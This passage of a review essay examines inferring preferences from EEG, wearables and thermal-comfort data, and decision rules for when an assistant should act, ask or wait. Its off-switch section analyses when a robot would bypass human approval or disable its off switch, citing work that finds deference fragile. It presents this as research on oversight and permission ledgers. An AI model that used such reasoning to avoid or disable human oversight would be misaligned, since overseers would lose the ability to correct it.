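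Even the lower figure may overstate how well the method works. The researchers appear to have held out one response at a time for testing, which would leave up to five other viewings of the same face, with the same grade, in the training data. A classifier could then do well partly by recognising the response to a particular face.

The paper's more striking claim is that brain responses can reveal preferences people do not report, and can even contradict what people say. Davis and colleagues ranked all the faces by their popularity with the group. They then took the faces a participant never picked and tested whether that participant's brain responses distinguished those in the top third from those in the bottom third. Across the 25 participants with suitable data, the average AUC was 0.60, and the classifier beat chance for 13 of them.

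Attention could produce the same result. Participants had to count the attractive faces, and the brain responds more strongly to things that matter to a task, whether or not the person likes them. This response is largest over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. For unpicked faces, popularity affected the signal at the parietal electrode but not at the frontal one, whereas reported preferences affected both. This pattern is consistent with participants briefly considering a popular face and then rejecting it.

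Popular faces may also share obvious features. Davis and colleagues observed that their classifiers rarely rated older-looking faces as highly preferred, so the brain response may partly reflect apparent age. The sex of the face could matter even more. Participants attracted to women would seldom pick a man's face, so if their ranking covered all 240 faces, the bottom third was probably mostly male. A classifier could then separate popular from unpopular faces by distinguishing women from men, without detecting any hidden attraction.

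Participants could also leave a face unpicked without judging it unattractive. When choosing from 60 small pictures, they could overlook one or apply a stricter standard than they had a minute earlier. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the effect is unclear, and suggest that some participants may have thought a face attractive but "not my type". In that case the report was accurate about what the person wanted. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2024), from the same research group, warns that people may attend to content because it is salient rather than because it interests them. The warning is about behavioural signals, but it applies equally to brain signals. A better experiment would have participants count the faces they find unattractive. If the brain response then grew for those faces, it would reflect the task rather than attraction.

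The study does support the more modest conclusion that EEG carries some information about which images a person will pick. Similarly, *Introducing EEG Analyses to Help Personal Music Preference Prediction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that adding EEG, recorded with a portable headset, significantly improved predictions of how people rated music. But when people can answer, asking them may be more accurate. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (2019), participants compared pairs of movement paths, and the correct choice was the path with the smaller distance to a target. EEG identified the correct path 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the participants' own button presses.

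Marketing researchers have combined brain and eye measurements to predict what people will buy. The studies surveyed in *Multimodal consumer choice prediction using EEG signals and eye tracking* differ widely in method. One team combined two brief brain responses with pupil size, while another combined alpha waves with a record of which areas people looked at. These differences make it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better signal or from different processing. In *Machine-learning/deep-learning methods in neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience*, Bilucaglia, Mainardi and colleagues (2025) list low ecological validity, meaning a poor match between laboratory tasks and real life, among the field's persistent problems. Researchers have mainly used skin conductance to detect arousal, although Davis and colleagues cite a neural network that inferred valence from it.

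### Thermal comfort, where researchers ask for the preference

Whether someone wants a room warmer or cooler should be one of the easier preferences to predict from physiological signals. The preference concerns only temperature, which the body reacts to directly, and researchers can ask about it in a few seconds. A model trained on the answers learns to predict what the person wants without first identifying an emotion or other state.

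*Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors* (Liu, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) followed 14 people in California for two to four weeks. For at least 20 hours a day, they wore sensors for heart rate, movement and skin temperature at the wrist and ankle. At least 12 times a day, they reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither, giving an average of 275 answers each. Models trained separately for each person, using the sensor readings, air temperature near the body and local weather, predicted these answers with a median accuracy of 78 per cent.

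Much of that accuracy comes from the fact that people usually want no change. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also reported Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of correct predictions and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect prediction. The median was 0.24. Together with 78 per cent accuracy, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 71 per cent, although the two medians need not belong to the same person.

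A longer study gave similar accuracy. In *Personal comfort models based on a 6-month experiment*, Tartarini, Schiavon and colleagues (2022) collected more than 1,000 answers by smartwatch from each of 20 people in Singapore. The median accuracy score was 0.78 for all but one of the model types they tried, and they estimated that a model needs about 250 to 300 answers from its user.

In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Singapore data and collected new data from 72 people over four weeks. On the Singapore data, personal models had a median accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for always giving the person's most common answer. On the new data, personal models reached 0.78, compared with 0.75 for always giving the most common answer. The models did learn something, because on the Singapore data they scored 0.51 by macro-F1, which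 weights rare and common answers equally, while random guesses in roughly the person's usual proportions scored 0.39.

One participant in Singapore wanted no change in temperature in 225 of 231 answers. The model for this participant was right 97 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted none of the six times they wanted a change, which were the only times a heating system should have acted.

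Hirsch and colleagues mainly tested whether answers from similar people could replace a new user's own. They grouped people by personality, life satisfaction or earlier answers, then used each group's data to predict a member's preferences. By macro-F1, every group model did worse than random guessing. In their new data, air temperature had a correlation of 0.45 with what people wanted, compared with 0.02 for heart rate. If the relationship is linear, a thermometer on the desk was therefore more informative about preferences than a pulse sensor on the finger.

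Most wants are harder to infer from a wristband than a preference about temperature. "Warmer, cooler or no change" covers nearly everything a heater can do, but no such short list covers what a stressed person might want. Collecting the answers is also a burden on participants. Liu and colleagues paid theirs at least 20 dollars a day, and six of the original 20 still quit early.

### What people respond to and what they would endorse

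Even a model that perfectly predicted what attracts a person might not identify the preferences that matter for acting on their behalf. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The wearer may feel a strong pull to look at every message but enjoy few of them. Endorsement differs from both, since the wearer may enjoy the messages and still wish, on reflection, to spend the evening without them.

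In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as having layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and general values. These can conflict at a single moment. A wearer who feels like declining their sister's call may also want to settle a plan with her and think of themselves as someone who answers family. Kanwal and Tran add that bodily states such as hunger and arousal change what people find desirable. Stress could therefore alter the preference an assistant is trying to infer, and the wearer, once calm, might reject what they wanted ten minutes earlier. Which of these preferences should count is partly a moral question, discussed in a later section.

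Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how such conflicts can mislead even a well-meaning observer. A party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it, thinking the guest loves them. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, so the amount eaten does not by itself show whether the guest wants more.

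Their mathematical model applies this to someone scrolling through online content. An impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control. After each item, system 2 still has something to gain from the session with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next automatically, whatever system 2 would prefer. If the content is good enough for the user to start at all, the average session length is

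$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-q}}_{\text{items of value}}+\underbrace{\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{items past the point of value}}.$$

With $q=0.8$, the user gains something from five items on average. They view one more than they wanted to if $p$ is 0.5, and nine more if $p$ is 0.9. This increase in $p$ lengthens the session from six items to 14 without adding anything that system 2 values, yet a platform that treats time spent as a sign of preference would count it as a success. If $p$ rises further, system 2 may decide that visiting is no longer worthwhile, so use can climb steadily until the user suddenly quits.

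*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes the general difficulty. An algorithm learns to predict behaviour, but its designers want to know a mental state that the behaviour only partly reflects, so they must "invert" the process by which that state led to the behaviour. More behavioural data improves the prediction but doesn't solve the inversion problem. For example, Tartarini and colleagues describe a study that inferred people's thermal preferences from when they switched on the heating in their office chairs, but some of them were using it to relieve back pain.

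Kleinberg et al. also report an audit of Facebook in the United States, which found that the algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower. An audit in India found the same for friends of another religion. In surveys, users valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. The algorithm that suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg et al. conclude that the ranking algorithm had learned from quick, automatic reactions that did not match users' considered preferences.

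Sweating is more automatic than clicking, so if automatic responses are the less reliable guide to what people really want, sweat should be a worse guide than clicks. Davis and colleagues argue instead that physiological signals estimate preference more directly because they do not depend on how people use an interface. Both views can be right about different things. A brain response may be closer to someone's first reaction to a face, but a decision to decline a call should rest on more than a first reaction.

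Asking has a problem too, because a question can help create the preference it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. An assistant that asks "Shall I give you some peace and quiet?" will probably get a yes more often than one that asks "Shall I reject this call?" Designers can reduce the problem by wording questions neutrally and asking again once the wearer knows the outcome.

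### Correcting the model, and the trouble with silence

A simple preference model can keep a running count for each state and action. Suppose the designers start from the assumption that the wearer wants dimmer lights in 60 per cent of stressed moments, and give this the weight of ten answers, six of them yes. If the wearer then says yes in three of the next ten stressed moments, the estimate becomes

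$$P(\text{want}\mid\text{stress})=\frac{6+3}{10+10}=0.45.$$

The more answers the wearer gives, the less the starting assumption matters.

An override is harder to interpret than an answer. If the wearer turns the lights back up, they may not have been stressed, or they may have been stressed and wanted the light. The assistant should correct its detector in the first case and its estimate of what the wearer wants when stressed in the second. To distinguish the two cases, it needs information about both how the wearer felt and whether they wanted the action.

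Silence is harder still. Let $w$ be the share of actions that the wearer wanted and $r$ the share of unwanted actions that they reverse. If they never reverse an action they wanted, then

$$P(\text{no override})=w+(1-w)(1-r).$$

Suppose the wearer wanted 25 per cent of the assistant's actions and reverses half of the unwanted ones. They will leave 62.5 per cent of the actions alone, so an assistant that counts silence as approval will estimate its success rate at two and a half times the true figure. The estimate will be even higher when unwanted actions are harder to notice. For example, if the assistant declines calls, with the same 25 per cent wanted, and the wearer discovers and corrects only one unwanted refusal in ten, they will leave 92.5 per cent alone.

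Silence is some evidence that the wearer wanted the action. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they wanted an action they did not reverse is $w/P(\text{no override})$, which is 40 per cent for the lights, up from 25, but only 27 per cent for the calls. The bias may be worst when the wearer is stressed, because they have less attention to spare for correcting an assistant. The error can then grow, since an inflated estimate leads to more actions, and the silence after them seems to confirm the estimate.

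Search engines face a similar problem. According to Kleinberg et al., people click on results near the top of a page partly because they stop reading early, so a result without clicks may be one that nobody saw. Researchers used eye tracking to measure this effect, and developers then improved their ranking algorithms by allowing for it. An assistant could make the same kind of correction if it knew $r$, since the share of actions that the wearer wanted is

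$$w=1-\frac{\text{override rate}}{r}.$$

But overrides alone are not enough to determine $r$. If a user reverses 10 per cent of an assistant's actions, the assistant might be right 90 per cent of the time and the user catches every mistake, or it might be right only 50 per cent of the time and the user catches a fifth of its mistakes.

A system can train itself without any response from the user. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) used data from Liu and colleagues to model each person's thermal preference, then trained a simulated temperature controller on the models' predictions. The controller earned a reward when the model predicted that the person would want no further change, and incurred penalties for large or frequent adjustments. For one participant, the model was right 89 per cent of the time but had a kappa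 of zero, so it did no better than chance. A controller trained on such a model can earn high rewards without making anyone more comfortable. The simulation can be used, as the paper proposes, to compare controllers before testing them in a building, but it cannot correct the preference model.

Kleinberg et al. suggest asking a small number of people what they want, then using the answers to interpret a much larger body of behavioural data. The equivalent for a single wearer is to ask about a random sample of moments. If the wearer says they wanted 12 of 50 randomly chosen actions, the estimated share of wanted actions is 24 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The sample should include moments when the assistant did nothing, because otherwise it will miss help that the wearer wanted and did not get. It must also be random, because wearers mostly volunteer feedback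 after conspicuous mistakes. Unanswered questions bring back the problem of silence, since the wearer may be least likely to reply when most stressed.

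## How a system decides whether to act, ask or wait

After an alert, the wearer in the running example wants dimmer lights about 25 per cent of the time. An assistant that dims them after every alert would be wrong three times out of four, but the mistake is small and may be worth risking. Declining a phone call with the same chance of being wrong seems reckless. Decision theory accounts for the difference by weighing how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as how likely it is.

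### Two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their e-mail. When a user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to edit.

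To choose between these, Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. Let $G$ mean that the user wants the action and $\neg G$ that they don't, and let $p$ be the probability of $G$. Write $A$ for acting, $\neg A$ for doing nothing and $D$ for asking (dialogue). The expected utilities are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}\quad & p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)\\
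\text{do nothing:}\quad & p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)\\
\text{ask:}\quad & p\,u(D,G)+(1-p)\,u(D,\neg G).
\end{aligned}
$$

Plotted against $p$, each of these is a straight line, and the best option is whichever line is highest. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than simply taking a wanted one, so it tends to be best in the middle. Setting "do nothing" equal to "ask" gives the probability above which asking is better than doing nothing:

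$$p_{\text{ask}}=\frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(D,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(D,\neg G)]+[u(D,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

Setting "ask" equal to "act" gives the probability above which acting is better than asking:

$$p_{\text{act}}=\frac{u(D,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(D,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(D,G)]}.$$

The first threshold, $p_{\text{ask}}$, weighs the nuisance of a needless question against the benefit of help the user would otherwise miss. The harm of a wrong action affects only the second threshold, $p_{\text{act}}$. If $p_{\text{act}}$ is lower than $p_{\text{ask}}$, asking is never the best option, and a single threshold separates doing nothing from acting.

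### The call and the lights

Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking a wanted action and correctly doing nothing are each worth 1.0 to the wearer, while failing to take a wanted action is worth 0.4. Asking is worth 0.9 if the wearer wants the action and 0.85 if they don't. Both values are below 1.0 because even a useful question interrupts the wearer. These numbers are the same for declining a call and dimming the lights. Only the value of an unwanted action differs, at 0.2 for declining the call and 0.85 for dimming the lights.

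For the call, the thresholds are

$$p_{\text{ask}}=\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.5}\approx0.23,\qquad p_{\text{act}}=\frac{0.65}{0.65+0.1}\approx0.87.$$

The assistant should let the phone ring below 23 per cent, ask between 23 and 87 per cent, and decline the call without asking only above 87 per cent. For the lights, $p_{\text{act}}$ is zero, because an unwanted dimming is no worse than a needless question. Asking is therefore never best, and acting beats doing nothing when

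$$p>\frac{1.0-0.85}{(1.0-0.85)+(1.0-0.4)}=0.20.$$

If the probability is 25 per cent in both cases, the expected utilities are:

| Option | Declining the call | Dimming the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Ask | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Do nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If an assistant is equally unsure whether the wearer wants the lights dimmed or a call declined, it should dim the lights without asking but ask before declining the call. The wearer can undo an unwanted dimming at once, but may discover a declined call too late.

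Designers can therefore make unrequested action more acceptable by making it easier to undo, without improving the sensor. With the other utilities unchanged, asking stops being worthwhile once the utility of an unwanted action exceeds 0.82. An assistant might reach that level by silencing the ringtone while leaving the call on the screen. Similarly, when LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing a date, which Horvitz describes as "doing less" but doing it correctly.

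The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. Dimming the lights by mistake would be much worse when the wearer is on the stairs than on the sofa.

### What an answer is worth

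In Horvitz's rule, the designer assigns a utility to asking directly. A more general method calculates it from what the system could do with the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this method for AI agents that receive incomplete requests. Let $b$ be the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. After question $q$ and answer $y$, its beliefs become $b_y$. The value of information is the expected improvement,

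$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b),$$

and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost $c$ of the question to the user.

For the call, the assistant's best choice without an answer is to do nothing, which is worth 0.85. If the wearer always answers correctly, the assistant will always do the right thing, which is worth 1.0, so an answer adds 0.15. Asking the question subtracts 0.1 when the wearer wants the action and 0.15 when they don't, or 0.1375 on average. The net gain from asking is therefore 0.0125, the unrounded difference between the two options in the table. For the lights, acting without an answer is already worth 0.8875, so an answer adds only 0.1125, less than asking subtracts.

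If the assistant asks what is making the wearer stressed, it may learn a lot about their day, but the answer helps with this decision only if it could change what happens to the call. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested this difference between informative and useful answers on ambiguous questions. Their system, REVOIR, estimates how much an answer would improve the result. With one language model, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

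REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

The result closest to the lights example comes from a version of the question-answering task in which users could correct the system afterwards. Acting then gives the system information, because a correction reveals what the user wanted. REVOIR relied on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method. But the users in these tests were language models, which don't get tired of correcting mistakes and responded to every wrong answer, whereas a wearer would miss some.

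Dong and colleagues compared their method with simpler rules, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned simple rule in 18 of 20 conditions. In the combined animal and disease task, the best simple rule was to ask until the model was 90 per cent confident when the penalty for each question was low, but not to ask at all when the penalty was highest. A confidence level chosen for one setting can therefore work badly in another.

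The method did worse when asking a question carried a large penalty. At the largest penalty tested, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly should not lose on average by asking them, because it can always choose not to ask. The agent had probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The same models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

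Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary AI agents generally asked fewer questions when their reasoning effort was increased, and their answers were not consistently better. The extra reasoning seemed to go into composing an answer rather than checking the agents' interpretation of the request.

### How people choose between asking and acting

People make a similar trade-off, though they don't follow the formula exactly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When there were many drinks, participants asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's taste. When there were few, they tended to list everything, and uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked.

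Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information:

$$\text{expected regret}=\sum_g P(g)\left[\max_r U(g,r)-U(g,r^*)\right].$$

$g$ is what the other person might want, $r$ is a possible response and $r^*$ is the response that looks best now. In the call example, $r^*$ is to do nothing, which loses 0.6 in the 25 per cent of cases where the wearer wanted the call declined. The expected regret is therefore 0.15, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

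A second experiment, with 120 people, varied how serious a mistake would be. In one scenario, the participant might open the wrong kitchen cabinet, and in another, break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a 100-point scale, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when an instruction was ambiguous than when it was clear. Further ambiguity made them less willing to act but no more likely to ask. When a mistake would be more serious, they rated themselves only about four points more likely to ask.

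People therefore seem to notice whether there is any doubt more readily than they weigh how bad a mistake would be. But the experiments are weak evidence about real interruptions, because participants only imagined the situations and the researchers did not vary how burdensome it was to ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues also point out that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing a tedious answer with a broken door. An assistant has the same problem when it compares a needless question with a missed call.

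### When to ask and when to wait

A useful question can come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on office and programming tasks with a piece of information missing. The researchers supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of steps. They reasoned that an answer cannot help with work the agent has already committed to:

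$$\text{VoI}(t)\le \text{VoI}(0)\,[1-C(t)],$$

where $C(t)$ is the share of actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing information.

On one set of short tasks, agents given three attempts succeeded 78 per cent of the time when told the goal after 10 per cent of the steps, 50 per cent when told after 30 per cent, and 40 per cent when never told. Supplying missing information about which data to use helped for longer, until about halfway through. On a set of programming tasks, agents told the goal after 90 per cent of the steps still succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when never told. The results therefore don't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

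When a phone rings, the user's reply to the assistant may be useful for only half a minute. By then, the assistant has declined the call or the caller has given up. The assistant also needs a rule for what to do if the user doesn't reply. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it thought the user probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. The equivalent for a call is to let the phone ring.

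Asking too early is also a problem. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer with longer messages. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user was likely to be ready.

Delay can also improve the decision itself. In *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for systems that act without being asked, the value of staying silent includes the option to observe more and act later. Horvitz's calculation, as applied to the lights, leaves this out. Suppose that in five minutes, new readings will either raise the probability that the wearer wants dimmer lights to 65 per cent or lower it to 5 per cent. A one-in-three chance of the higher figure keeps the average at 25 per cent. If the assistant waits, then dims the lights only after the higher reading, its expected utility is

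$$\tfrac13(0.9475)+\tfrac23(0.97)\approx0.96,$$

compared with 0.89 for acting now. Waiting is better unless the delay itself costs more than about 0.075. The assistant has less reason to wait with the call, because the phone will stop ringing before its readings become much clearer.

### The off-switch game

Asking the user helps only if the system respects the answer, and a system that is confident it knows best might avoid oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to accept oversight. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has three options. It can bypass the human and immediately take an action worth $U$ to them, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

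If the human always chooses correctly, they allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. The robot's gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ge0.$$

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is not certain whether the action is good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good does slightly better by waiting, because the human will stop the action only if it would do harm.

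The call fits this model if doing nothing counts as 0 and declining the call counts as 0.6 if the wearer wants that and −0.8 if they don't. With a 25 per cent chance that they want it, declining has an expected value of −0.45, so the assistant should do nothing if it can't consult the wearer. If it defers to them, it gains 0.6 in a quarter of cases and nothing in the rest, or 0.15 on average. This equals the value of a perfect answer in the earlier calculation, because the off-switch game assumes that human judgement is perfectly accurate and that consulting it carries no penalty. For the lights, deferring gains 0.1125, so in this model the assistant should wait for approval there too. It acted without asking in the earlier calculation only because asking carried a penalty.

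The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They model an imperfect human as someone who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, allowing the action with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more random choices. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting is

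$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. The second is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot's best guess at random with probability $\Pr(C)$. A robot has no reason to wait if its model leaves no uncertainty about the action and allows that the human may be wrong.

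The same trade-off applies to a stressed wearer. If they answer wrongly with probability $e$, deferring about the call is worth

$$0.25(1-e)(0.6)-0.75e(0.8)=0.15-0.75e.$$

An error rate of 10 per cent halves the value of the user's answer, to 0.075, which is less than the penalty for asking. Above 20 per cent, asking would do more harm than good even without that penalty, if the assistant obeyed the answer. In that case the assistant should leave the phone ringing. Stress would have to impair someone's judgement severely to justify declining the call against their stated wish.

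Later work shows how much these results depend on the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people make errors, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, minor changes, such as repeating the game or attaching a penalty to human feedback, can remove the robot's reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn more elsewhere, it might have reason to disable the switch and decide later.

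The human may also lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the new system fails harmlessly. The user can answer only yes or no, without knowing which type of code the assistant has. If the assistant always asks, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to run old code without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

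Better communication can remove this reason. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can make every decision without loss. But giving the human only somewhat more information sometimes backfires and makes the assistant defer less. A prompt that gives the caller's name and the assistant's reason for declining is more useful to the wearer than a bare "Decline?".

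### Errors in the probabilities and utilities

Horvitz's two thresholds are reliable only if the stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose the assistant overstates every probability by 20 percentage points, about the size of the average calibration error that Chai and colleagues found in stress detection. When the true chance that the wearer wants the call declined is 70 per cent, the assistant calculates 90 per cent and declines without asking. This has an expected utility of 0.76, compared with 0.89 for asking. With the lights, it calculates 25 per cent when the true chance is 5 per cent, so it acts, which has an expected utility of 0.86, compared with 0.97 for doing nothing. Actions with low thresholds are especially vulnerable to such errors, because a small overestimate can trigger them in ordinary moments when the wearer wants nothing.

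Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system made artificially unsure is more willing to defer but less useful, and that a system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

The utilities are usually less certain than the probabilities. If a needless question about the call had a utility of 0.80 instead of 0.85, the assistant should do nothing at 25 per cent instead of asking, and nobody can measure the wearer's irritation that precisely. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds, but most people would struggle to say how many needless questions are as bad as one missed call. A single figure for the call also leaves out large differences between callers, since declining a call from a hospital could be disastrous, while declining one from a salesperson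 does little harm.

### Questions over many decisions

A question that isn't worth asking for one decision may be worth asking if the answer also improves later ones. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its wearer wants dimmer lights after 45 per cent of alerts or only 5 per cent, and thinks these equally likely. If it learns which is true, it will dim the lights after every alert in the first case and never in the second, which raises its average utility from 0.8875 to about 0.944 per alert. If asking about the wearer's general preference reduces utility by 0.14, the total gain exceeds that loss by the third alert. REVOIR would leave out this later gain because it evaluates only one step ahead, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. The framework by Tang and colleagues includes the value of an answer for all later decisions, though this is much harder to calculate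 in practice.

Repeated questions also become more annoying. The illustrative stress detector described earlier would raise about 50 alerts a day, and a wearer who tolerates the first question may not tolerate the fiftieth. Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question, which they describe as a simplification. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a more realistic cost for a robot that helps people cook. The cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily over a period $T$:

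$$C(\Delta t)=C_{\max}-(C_{\max}-C_{\min})\frac{\Delta t}{T}\qquad\text{for }\Delta t<T,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the last question. After $T$, the cost stays at its minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds this cost, scaled for the number of possible goals. But uncertainty is a poor substitute for stakes. By this rule, the robot is as likely to ask whether someone wants red or white sauce as to ask whether they can safely eat nuts, provided it is equally unsure about both.

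Adding this penalty to Horvitz's rule makes the assistant ask less often, but also act without asking at lower confidence. Suppose a recent question adds a penalty of 0.05 to the next one. The assistant then asks about the call only when its confidence is between 31 and 80 per cent, instead of between 23 and 87 per cent. Between 23 and 31 per cent, it now neither asks nor acts, as intended. But between 80 and 87 per cent, it now declines the call without asking, merely because it asked about something else a few minutes ago. The same problem arises with repeated actions. A value of 0.85 may be right for one unwanted dimming but not for dozens in a day, and experiments are needed to find out how people react to such actions.

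### Confidence and authorization

Even with perfect probabilities and utilities, Horvitz's rule does not account for whether the wearer has allowed the assistant to decline calls. Designers could subtract a penalty for acting without permission, but the assistant would then weigh permission against the value of acting. A penalty of 0.05 would only raise the threshold for declining a call from 87 to 93 per cent. A larger penalty would stop the assistant from acting without permission only until it judged an action valuable enough to outweigh the penalty.

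Tang and colleagues instead keep two separate records. One is the system's belief $b_t$ about the user and the situation, which it updates with every observation. The other is a permission ledger $\kappa_t$, which lists what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. The ledger changes only through a verified act of permission, $f_t^{\text{perm}}$, such as giving, changing or withdrawing consent:

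$$\kappa_{t+1}=K(\kappa_t,a_t,f_t^{\text{perm}}),$$

where $a_t$ is the system's last action and $K$ is the fixed rule for updating the ledger. A wearer who leaves the lights dimmed may change the assistant's belief about what they like, but this doesn't add anything to the ledger. Nor does a prediction that they would agree if asked.

At each moment, the system may choose only from the actions that pass two tests:

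$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adm}}=\{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}(\kappa_t):\Pr[L(a)>H]\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The system first checks that the ledger permits the action, then that the chance of a severe loss, one greater than $H$, is no more than a small limit $\varepsilon$. It compares expected utilities only if the action passes both tests. For example, if one in 500 unidentified calls is an emergency and the limit is one in 1,000, the assistant must not decline these calls even with permission, because the risk is twice the limit.

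At a probability of 25 per cent, dimming the lights without asking had the highest expected utility, but if the wearer has never permitted it, the assistant can only ask or do nothing. Asking is slightly better, at 0.86 compared with 0.85, and the wearer can reply with standing permission for future evenings, meaning consent in advance that they can withdraw. Even with permission, the assistant should leave the lights alone if the probability is only 10 per cent.

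A permission check may also be easier to make reliable than an estimate of what someone wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, makes a similar argument in *New paper*, a post about a reply to the off-switch game. It argues for studying systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, even if their beliefs and goals are wrong. A ledger that blocks unauthorized requests to the phone's software could be such a component. It would still need clear entries, because permission to "keep my evenings quiet" does not specify whether the assistant may decline a call from the wearer's sister.

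Under a strict rule, the assistant must sometimes hold back when acting would have been right. If it estimates a 99 per cent chance that the wearer wants a call declined, asking for permission has an expected utility of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for acting. The loss could be far greater if the wearer is unconscious and cannot answer, so wearers would have to authorize emergency actions beforehand. The formulas cannot determine whether respect for a person's choices justifies these losses, because that is a moral question.
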